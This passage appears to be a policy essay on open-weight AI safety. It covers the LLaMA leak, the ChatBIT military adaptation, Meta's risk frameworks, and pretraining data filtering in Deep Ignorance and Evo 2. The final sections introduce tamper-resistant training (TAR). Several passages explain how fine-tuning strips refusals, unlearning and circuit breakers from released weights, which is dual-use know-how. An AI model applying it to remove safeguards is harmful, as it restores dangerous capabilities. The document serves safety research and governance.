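On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to LLaMA, someone posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so Meta couldn't stop the copying by shutting down one server. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Someone also proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's official code page, next to the application form.

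According to Analytics India Magazine, the leaker had apparently left a unique identifier in the files, which was meant to help Meta trace leaks. Several days later, Meta had taken no visible action and the torrent still worked. An identifier can discourage an approved researcher with a career to protect from leaking the model, but it can't limit what anyone does with the model after a leak.

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued instead that earlier open language models had so far done much more good than harm. It also noted that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions but were withholding the resulting weights while they talked to Meta. Anyone with worse intentions could use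 the leaked copy, so after the leak Meta's rules mostly burdened the people who were willing to follow them.

In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023) published, asked how Meta had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. The senators thought Meta's vetting had been minimal. They also said the company appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment before the release, according to Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern*.

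The complaint about risk assessment matters more than the one about vetting. Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but a lab can't count on any vetting to prevent one when hundreds of people get the weights. It should assess a gated model's risks as if it were publishing the weights, and share them this widely only if it could accept a leak.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI", according to VentureBeat. Experts told the site that the letter was a threat to open-source AI. Meta opened its models further in July 2023 with the release of Llama 2, which people could download after accepting a licence and a list of forbidden uses.

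### ChatBIT

Military use was on that list. In November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) showed how little the ban could do. Reuters had seen a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers at three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions.

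There is little evidence of how capable ChatBIT is. According to EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024), the paper claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* instead said that ChatBIT itself performed about 90% as well as GPT-4. Reuters noted that the researchers hadn't explained how they measured performance or said whether anyone had put the tool into service. Researchers with military ties therefore did repurpose Llama, but the case doesn't show that Llama gave the PLA an ability it would otherwise have lacked.

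Reports also differ on which model the researchers used. The Japan Times (2024), which carried the Reuters story, named the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* named Llama-13B, which suggests the first generation. The researchers could have downloaded Llama 2 openly and ignored its terms, but if they used the first LLaMA, they may have had a leaked copy and never agreed to any terms with Meta.

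Meta rejected the allegation, according to Mobile World Live. It told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. This is a reasonable argument about marginal risk and would apply to almost any older open model, but it also implies that Meta expected little from its own ban. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote in a commentary that enforcing the military ban in Llama 3's policy remained a challenge.

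William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters he doubted that anyone could shut China out, because the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborated so closely, according to Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. If he is right, withholding Llama's weights would have closed only one of China's several routes to the technology.

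### A harmful use or a harmful user

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national-security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. An American analyst could now use Llama to sort intelligence and prepare decisions, which is much the same work as ChatBIT's. Meta's policy had previously ruled out both uses, but with the exception it allowed or forbade this work depending on who was doing it.

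A good practical argument for the exception is that American contractors were likely to obey the ban, while the Chinese researchers had ignored it or never agreed to it. A ban that restrains only one side could leave that side worse off without making anyone safer. Meta could also argue that it trusted elected governments to use military AI more responsibly than the PLA would.

But a rule about who may use a model only works if the lab knows who the users are, and Meta no longer knew after letting almost anyone download the weights. The exception also made the ban look like a preference for Meta's own country, since a Chinese lab could use the same reasoning to forbid military use of its model but exempt the PLA.

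An American defence project built on Llama would have counted as repurposing on 3 November but not a day or two later, even though the model and the damage it could do were the same. If a lab is concerned about damage rather than repurposing itself, it has to decide which outcomes to prevent.

### Meta's thresholds for catastrophe

Meta (2025) tried to do this in its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025 to meet a commitment it had signed in May 2024. The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, whereas many safety policies start from what a model can do. These outcomes include an automated break-in at a well-protected company and the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios that could cause it and the abilities a model would need to make them work, then tests its models for those abilities.

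The framework covers an outcome only if there is a plausible path to it, it would be catastrophic, existing tools do not already make it possible, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to reverse. These criteria leave out much of the harm that people have done with open models. Abuse imagery causes terrible harm to individual children, but it spreads gradually and offenders could make it before AI. ChatBIT would probably fall outside the framework too, because armies already had ways to process intelligence.

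Meta rated a model "high" risk if it gave significant help toward a threat scenario without making the scenario possible. It would not release such a model outside the company, and only a core research team could use it until safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate". A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk. Meta promised to stop developing a critical model, restrict access to a few experts and look for safeguards.

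The framework defined "uniquely" to mean that the scenario would not happen without this particular model, which made the critical rating hard to reach. If two companies each had a model that could guide the same attack, neither model would meet the definition. Meta's promise to stop would therefore become harder to trigger as a dangerous ability spread to more models.

Meta also left itself a way out of this promise. After pausing, it would check whether any other obstacle stood between the scenario and a catastrophe. If so, it would add that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and reassess the model, which could then move down to high. This is sensible if the obstacle is real, since carrying out one step of an attack doesn't complete it. But Meta would be changing its test after seeing the result, while an expensive model was on hold.

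A "leadership team" would approve releases, but the framework didn't name the team's members. Meta acknowledged that nobody could yet measure "significant uplift" with a fixed number, so the rating depended on the judgement of experts and senior managers.

### The 2026 revision

Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. The new version covers more models but no longer contains an explicit instruction to stop.

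| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is high risk if | It gives significant help toward a threat scenario | Releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one |
| What Meta does | Does not release it, and works to reduce the risk to moderate | Releases it only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| A model is critical risk if | It would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk |
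| What Meta does | Stops development until it finds adequate safeguards | Continues only if the risks are within "acceptable levels" |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |
| Risks covered | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of human control over AI |

The two versions differ less in practice than their wording suggests. The 2025 version already allowed development to continue once Meta had found adequate safeguards, and the 2026 version still requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The broader test is an improvement, because a model can substantially contribute to an attack even if a rival's model could do the same. Naming two responsible people also makes it easier to hold someone to account. But a rule to stop is easier to check than a rule to continue within acceptable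 levels, and in both versions Meta judges its own model.

The 2026 version is also more specific about tests. For hacking, Meta starts with simple challenges in which a model must break into a single weakly defended target or solve a self-contained puzzle. If the model's success rate within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high risk and won't deploy it until it has gone through harder tests against realistic networks or software.

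The framework's most useful addition for an open lab is its rule on fine-tuning. When Meta considers publishing weights, it must assume that attackers can train the model further, and it must itself train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. Some of the framework's other standards are nearly irrelevant to open models because someone with the weights can train refusals away. One such standard, which could be useful for a hosted service, requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. An open model that reached the high threshold would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which are much harder to build.

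### Closing the best model and opening a smaller one

When Meta published its first framework, it said open-sourcing AI "is not optional; it is essential", according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that such powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, the company launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Meta explained the launch decision in a safety report with sections on chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

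By keeping Muse Spark closed, Meta retained control of it and also stopped competitors from copying its weights, so the decision alone doesn't show how much safety concerns motivated Meta.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model that runs on a powerful personal computer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), it was Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, 16 months earlier. Artificial Analysis scored it 35 on its index of general ability, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, which was still closed at the time. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day criticising American restrictions that he said benefited foreign labs.

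Muse Glimmer is open, but much of its ability comes from Muse Spark, which is closed. Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), describes the use of distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. For most of the initial training, Meta trained Muse Glimmer to match the probabilities that Muse Spark gave to possible next words. Later training used Muse Spark's successful attempts at tasks and its feedback. A lab that keeps its best model behind a hosted service can therefore still release part of that model's ability in a form it can't monitor or withdraw.

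Meta also dropped the kind of licence it had used for Llama and released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't forbid particular uses. The model's documentation mentions a separate usage policy and excludes illegal uses, including breaches of trade rules. But building another military tool like ChatBIT on Muse Glimmer would not in itself break the copyright licence. The old ban on military use achieved little, so dropping it probably removes very little protection.

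### The safety evidence for Muse Glimmer

According to Meta's documentation, which the software company Unsloth reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model falls outside the Advanced AI Scaling Framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still assessed it as a precaution and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

The evidence is strongest for chemistry and biology. Meta gave Muse Glimmer six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving and compared its results with those of other open models. Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 did better on four of the six. Muse Glimmer led its size class on the other two. On one of these, a test about laboratory protocols, it scored 80.2%, close to the 81.9% scored by Moonshot's far larger Kimi K3. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. That conclusion is a fair use of marginal risk,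 because the models in the comparison were already available for download and two of them were about as easy to run.

The hacking rating has weaker support. Meta based it on Muse Glimmer being broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received the same rating. But Muse Spark was a closed model, and the framework requires fine-tuning in hacking tests only when outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, so Muse Spark's rating may not have covered what an attacker could do with the weights. Muse Glimmer could be weaker than Muse Spark as released and still become more useful to a hacker after further training.

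This gap can arise because the framework covers only three kinds of model: those likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models, those that match one Meta has already found dangerous, and those that took enormous computing power to train. A smaller open model can fall outside all three categories, even though Meta loses nearly all control over it on release.

When Meta launched Muse Glimmer, it said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). That release would be a harder test of Meta's rules. Meta's framework requires an updated safety report for certain changes, and gives the open release of a closed model as an example. For a model of that size, the report should show what Meta found when it tried to train the model to do harm.

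In his August essay, Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). Directors, rather than the managers who built a model, could then decide what counts as safe enough. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so directors who blocked a release he wanted could lose their seats.

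## Deep Ignorance and Evo 2: leaving dangerous data out of training

A lab that fine-tunes its own model toward harm before release, as Meta's framework requires, learns how dangerous an attacker could make it. To make the model less useful to an attacker, the lab has to change it. One way is data filtering, which removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Two open projects tried this with biology in 2025. EleutherAI and the UK's AISI trained language models without text related to biological weapons, in a project called Deep Ignorance. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained a DNA model called Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi.

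### Why missing knowledge is hard to restore

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they process an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples to shape a model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses, but this mostly leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

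Refusal is a general behavior, so further training on a few examples of compliance on one subject can undo refusals on many others. Some developers try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this too.

Facts don't carry over in the same way. If a model was never trained on research about a family of viruses, teaching it 100 facts about them doesn't supply the thousands of others it would need to be useful. An attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on a lot of it, which takes more work than switching off a habit.

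The drawback is that a lab has to filter its data before pretraining, the most expensive stage. Casper and colleagues warn that a lab may discover only at the end of a long run that its filter worked badly, and then have to start again. Anyone who builds on another lab's weights, as Yannic Kilcher did with GPT-4chan, can no longer filter the pretraining data.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

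The team used published biology as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge. It chose material that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, such as research on how viruses mutate. This let the team test the idea and release its models without handling anything truly dangerous.

The first stage of the filter checked documents against a list of keywords. To build the list, the team had an AI model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the target subjects, then kept only the 6,178 terms that appeared much more often in those papers than in general biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. About 92% of the general web documents passed this way.

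A small language model that the team had trained on nearly 200,000 examples to tell the target biology from other text checked the rest. It scored each document from 0 to 1, and the team removed anything above about 0.01. The team chose such a low threshold because it preferred losing harmless documents to missing dangerous ones.

Searching for words takes very little computation, and the second stage examined only the few documents that the first had flagged. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 AI chips. Building and running the filter used 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

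The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Most of this was general web text, but the last 50 billion tokens contained more science and more examples of following instructions. One model was trained on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered in different ways. All had the same design and processed the same amount of text, so differences in their scores are good evidence of what the filtering did. Few labs can afford to train the same model several times for comparison. This team's computing contract for pretraining came to $476,000.

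### What the models could still answer

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, which is higher than many models would score by knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone, leaving 868.

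They also used a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they measured the probability the model gives each answer separately. The model never sees the options side by side, so it has less opportunity to eliminate bad ones.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only, throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
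| Keywords only, then both stages for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored roughly ten points above guessing, about half the unfiltered model's margin. That remaining margin may reflect some real knowledge and some skill at taking tests. The team ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored lower because the filter had removed so many exam questions that they didn't recognise the format. When it gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice with multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points and the gap between them barely changed.

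Filtering barely changed the models' general ability. The model filtered by keywords alone scored half a point lower on average than the unfiltered one, and the other two filtered models scored slightly higher. Most of that gain came from a single test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. But the results do suggest that a lab can filter out a specialised subject without obvious damage to a model's other abilities.

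However, the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. The team stopped training once that model reached 50% on the original version of WMDP-Bio, and the finished models were weaker than other open models of their size. A larger model trained on far more text might infer more dangerous knowledge from the data left after filtering.

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. They chose circuit breaking over TAR, which trains a model to resist harmful retraining, because TAR was resource-intensive and had done badly in earlier tests. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two approaches performed about equally, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the harder version. On these results, a closed lab would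 have little reason to prefer filtering, since it controls who can change its model.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The difference appeared once the researchers trained the models further, beginning with harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject didn't improve. Even a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters could remove a post-training safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

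The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the target biology. They trained for 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one comparison across the kinds of tampering the team tried.

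O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this is enough. Retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $140 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. Anyone with the skill to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. The tests also covered only these particular attacks, and a better one might need less time.

O'Brien and colleagues think data would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Creating the WMDP tests and the accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000, so they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Material on real weapons should be even harder to assemble. The estimate is plausible but rough. Part of the $200,000 went to writing exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the team says nobody yet understands how the quality of the data affects the result. The estimate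 also assumes that expert help will stay expensive, but AI models already do some of the same work, and the team used one to build its keyword list.

Deep Ignorance also tried to strengthen the safeguard by training the models on false biology. It had another AI rewrite the removed papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This didn't clearly help, and the models' scores on the dangerous subject often went up. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. For now, leaving a subject out appears to work better than replacing it with false information.

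### When someone supplies the missing text

A filtered model can still use dangerous text supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking helped, because models with that safeguard often failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. But no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together.

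O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right text for a model could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is convincing for this test, since the team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The argument is less convincing for a difficult technical paper, because a novice who has the paper might well still need a model to explain it, identify what it leaves out and connect it with other papers. The experiment didn't measure that kind of help, which is closer to what governments worry about.

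A hosted service could use the same weakness to its advantage by running a filtered model for everyone and connecting it to a library of sensitive research only for approved users, such as vaccine developers. An open lab could similarly publish the filtered model and restrict only the library, leaving it to an institution that checks who is requesting access.

### What a filter throws away and what it misses

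The keyword list caught 98% of the target documents in a test on labelled text, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target subject. The labelled text included many borderline cases, so the 44% figure can't simply be applied to the whole web. Still, most of what the keywords removed from the training data was probably harmless. Keywords alone removed 8.4% of the general web documents, or about 35 million. When the team added the second stage and raised its threshold from 0.01 to 0.5, the filter removed only 0.9%.

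This is partly because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so the filter might remove an article about birth defects that mentions a vaccine. The four general tests would hardly detect such a loss, but a doctor or a vaccine researcher might notice it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that filtering could change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests miss. They expect better filters to reduce the problem, and the second stage already lets many of these documents back in.

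The documents a filter misses are harder to deal with. Suppose one web document in 1,000 concerns a dangerous subject and a filter misses 2% of those. About 8,000 of the 410 million web documents in this experiment would get through. In a collection 30 times as large, an equally accurate filter would miss about 250,000. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they will need stricter filters. The experiment used English web text, and an English keyword list would probably miss the same research in Chinese or Russian.

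Filtering also leaves a lab with a set of documents it has identified as the most sensitive in its collection. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. Several large developers had also said they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. This makes it hard to learn from failures. For example, Casper and colleagues note that filtering proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that such a result may depend on details that developers often don't publish.

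### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when a lab removes a whole field of science or engineering from the training data. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

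O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that writing an insult takes no special knowledge, and that a model may need to see some insults to recognise and avoid them. Building a weapon, by contrast, depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. If this hypothesis is right, filtering training data controls what a model knows much more reliably than how it behaves. The evidence so far comes from a handful of studies of fairly small models.

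The knowledge used in offensive hacking is hard to separate from what software developers know. A hacker has to read unfamiliar code, understand how networks operate and notice where a programmer has made a mistake. Developers need all of these skills too, and looking for a flaw to repair begins the same way as looking for one to exploit. The keyword method works in biology because some terms appear mainly in sensitive papers, but much of the hacking vocabulary also appears in ordinary manuals and security advice.

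A lab could remove step-by-step accounts of known cyberattacks from its training data. That might hold back a weak model, but a model that programs well could work out many attacks from the target software's documentation. Developers can also improve a model's programming through trial and error, without giving it any text about hacking, because a program runs in seconds and shows whether an attempt succeeded. Most laboratory work in biology doesn't allow such quick practice because it takes materials, equipment and days or weeks of waiting.

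Filtering training data can also hurt a lab commercially. Bengio and colleagues use programming to illustrate the conflict between safety and usefulness, because strong programming skills are highly valuable to legitimate users and could also help attackers. A model trained without advanced virology would still suit nearly all of its customers, but a lab that filtered out enough programming to prevent hacking would lose many users to competitors' models.

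Deep Ignorance offers no protection against hacking. The team used texts on offensive cybersecurity as examples of documents its classifier should keep, since they only wanted to remove biology. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive hacking among the field's unsolved problems. Nobody has shown that separating them is impossible, but a lab releasing a capable programming model shouldn't count on filtering to prevent its use for hacking.

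### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 processes DNA much as a language model processes text. DNA is a long sequence built from four chemical letters, and the model learns to predict which letter comes next. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the training data contained over 9.3 trillion letters, including more than 128,000 complete genomes. The larger version has 40 billion parameters. Biologists can use Evo 2 to estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, including in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also generate new sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium.

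In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues released the model's weights, code and training data. They left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data, but kept viruses that infect only bacteria.

Evo 2's developers said they left the viruses out because they didn't want an openly shared model to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. They had excluded the same viruses from the training data of an earlier model, Evo 1, and after its release outside experts warned that people might still misuse such models in unexpected ways. Some of those experts helped plan the exclusion and the safety tests for Evo 2.

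The tests suggest that the exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the next letter in the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its estimates of how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses were unrelated to laboratory measurements, although its estimates for bacterial and human proteins were useful. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were essentially random.

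Accounts of the exclusion sometimes make it sound broader than it was. AZoLifeSciences' *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life* (2026) says that the team left out pathogens of humans and other complex organisms. Brixi and colleagues describe leaving out viruses, which doesn't cover bacteria or fungi that cause disease. The exclusion also covers many viruses that pose no danger to people, so a plant scientist studying a virus that damages tomatoes gets no more help from Evo 2 than someone trying to do harm with smallpox would.

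Brixi and colleagues warned in the same paper that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* later found that further training could partly restore Evo 2's ability to make predictions about viruses that infect humans.

That result concerns prediction, which is far from producing a working virus. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* notes that making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is expensive and slow, which limits how quickly anyone can test a genome designed by AI. As with the drug-discovery model's list of candidate poisons, the lab work remains an obstacle. But the researchers' success does mean that Arc's tests of the released model couldn't show how it would behave after retraining.

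Evo 2 doesn't seem to be an isolated case. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested the same safeguard in protein models. It found that filtering weakened the targeted ability while leaving others largely intact, but that the effect didn't necessarily last when someone fine-tuned the model. AISI adds that specialised biological models are usually smaller than leading language models, which makes them easier to modify, and that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing the weights. On this evidence, filtering is a reason to think that a released model won't help someone who uses it unmodified, but a much weaker reason to think that the weights are safe with someone prepared to retrain them.

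### Controlling the sensitive data

If people can restore a model's missing ability by adding data, access to that data matters as much as the model's training. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, proposed that governments limit access to a small part of biological data. The proposal followed a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers supported the general idea of using data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology.

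The proposal would sort biological data into five risk levels and keep most of it open to everyone. According to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), the restrictions would apply only to a narrow band of new and sensitive data on pathogens, and governments would review them regularly as AI improved. The proposal is modeled on medical privacy, where researchers already apply to use identifiable health records and medical research continues.

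Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University and a co-author of both this proposal and the Evo 2 paper, said that legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but she objected to posting it "anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it". She noted that as long as virus data stayed public, others could use it to fine-tune models whose developers had left it out of training.

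For an open lab, leaving dangerous data out of training has an advantage over every control on the model itself. The lab can publish its weights for anyone to modify, and a person who wants to restore the missing ability still has to get the data from someone else. The requester would have to give a name and a reason, which creates a record that could help investigators later. The data holder could also refuse the request, an option the lab gave up when it released the weights.

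The most serious limitation is that the proposal covers only new data. Genomes that are already public have been copied many times, and a rule adopted in 2026 can't recall them, just as Meta couldn't recall LLaMA. The proposal therefore can't do much to repair the exclusion in Evo 2. It could affect later models, because laboratories keep producing data and some of it will be more useful for training than what exists now. Restricted data can also leak, as gated weights can.

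Governments would also have to decide what to restrict. Pannu said no expert-backed framework yet identified which datasets posed a meaningful risk, so developers were making these decisions on their own. An overly long list would slow work on vaccines and treatments. It could also shut out researchers in poorer countries, who may find it harder to satisfy an approval process designed around wealthy universities. Bloomfield and colleagues say governments should prevent this, but a committee that checks credentials will find it easier to trust institutions it already knows.

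Outbreaks would be the hardest test of any system for approving access to this data. When a new virus starts to spread, scientists everywhere need its genome immediately to develop tests and vaccines, but that is also when information about a dangerous virus is most sensitive. People could die if approval took even two weeks, so the system would need an emergency exception that worked within hours. Once a government used the exception, though, the data would be public for good.

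A separate proposal would control the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the Science paper with a framework published that January by the biosecurity programme of NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In the framework, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello recommend restricting access to biological AI tools according to each tool's risk. This could cover a model that is dangerous as soon as someone runs it, a danger that data controls can't address. But a developer that adopted the framework for its riskiest tools would have to stop publishing their weights or accept the same risk of a leak that Meta took with LLaMA. Data controls suit open labs better because the labs can keep publishing their models' weights.

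### Who holds what the model is missing

Deep Ignorance and Evo 2 both left dangerous data out of training. How long this safeguard is likely to last depends mostly on how easily someone else can obtain the missing data.

Arc had the simpler task because researchers store genomes with the name of the organism attached, so it could exclude whole categories of virus without guessing which organism each sequence came from. But these labels also help anyone who wants to put the sequences back, and many of the sequences are public. EleutherAI and AISI had to search for sensitive biology among hundreds of millions of unlabelled web pages, and they discarded a lot of harmless text in the process. An attacker would have the same difficulty finding the relevant material. The main ready-made collection of relevant papers is available only to people who register for it, and the team didn't publish the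 documents it had removed.

The experiments are too different for a direct comparison of how well the two models resisted retraining. One tested a language model on exam questions and the other tested a DNA model on predicting sequences, and no one has attacked both with equal effort. Still, the most plausible reason one safeguard looks more durable is that its missing data is harder to obtain. A safeguard can therefore weaken without any change to the model. If someone published a well-organised collection of the papers that Deep Ignorance removed, the cost of restoring that knowledge could fall from tens of thousands of dollars to little more than the price of renting chips.

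Before training, a lab that plans to rely on filtering can check who holds the material it wants to leave out, whether they know who downloads it, and how much work it would take to assemble it again. If anyone can download it in an afternoon, filtering will mainly stop casual users. That may be enough for a weak model, but for a strong one the lab would need either another safeguard or an agreement with whoever controls the data. Arc does not control the data on most of the viruses it left out.

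## TAR: training a model to resist harmful retraining

A lab can try to make its model's weights hard to retrain, even when it doesn't control the data the model wasn't trained on. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards or add harmful abilities once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a lab can only hope to make tampering too burdensome to be worthwhile. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several American universities published one of the best-known attempts, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in 2024.

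### The self-destructing model

The idea behind TAR comes from Stanford, where Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) assumed in *Self-Destructing Models* that people with bad intentions would eventually get hold of a capable model's weights, whatever its licence or access rules. They wanted a model that worked well for its intended purpose but gave an attacker pursuing a harmful task no advantage over training a new model from scratch.

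The researchers measured the head start by fine-tuning the released model and a model with random, untrained weights on the same small set of examples of the harmful task. The head start was the difference in accuracy. If the released model reached 85% and the untrained one 60%, the head start would be 25 points. A perfect self-destructing model would reduce it to zero. They also defined a version of the measure based on the amount of computing required, but left testing it to later work.

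The experiment used a very small language model and professional biographies. The researchers wanted the model to identify a person's profession but not their gender. Identifying gender was a stand-in for a government using AI to pick out members of a minority. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model to identify gender, and adjusted the weights so that the attempt would fail. The finished model could still identify professions, but even after fine-tuning it was about as bad at identifying gender as an untrained model. An older method, which tried to remove the gender information without simulating an attack, had no apparent effect on what an attacker could achieve.

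This was encouraging but very limited evidence, since it covered one simple task in a tiny model. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it.

### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used TAR to apply the same idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. They mainly wanted to keep the model from giving out knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking.

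They began with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Their version pushes the model's internal processing of text on that subject toward random noise, while continuing to train the model on ordinary text. An unlearned model does little better than guessing on questions about the subject until someone fine-tunes it. The rest of TAR is meant to make the unlearning last, by repeating these steps 750 times:

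1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on the dangerous subject for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. At several points during this simulated attack, test the copy on a separate sample of text about the subject.
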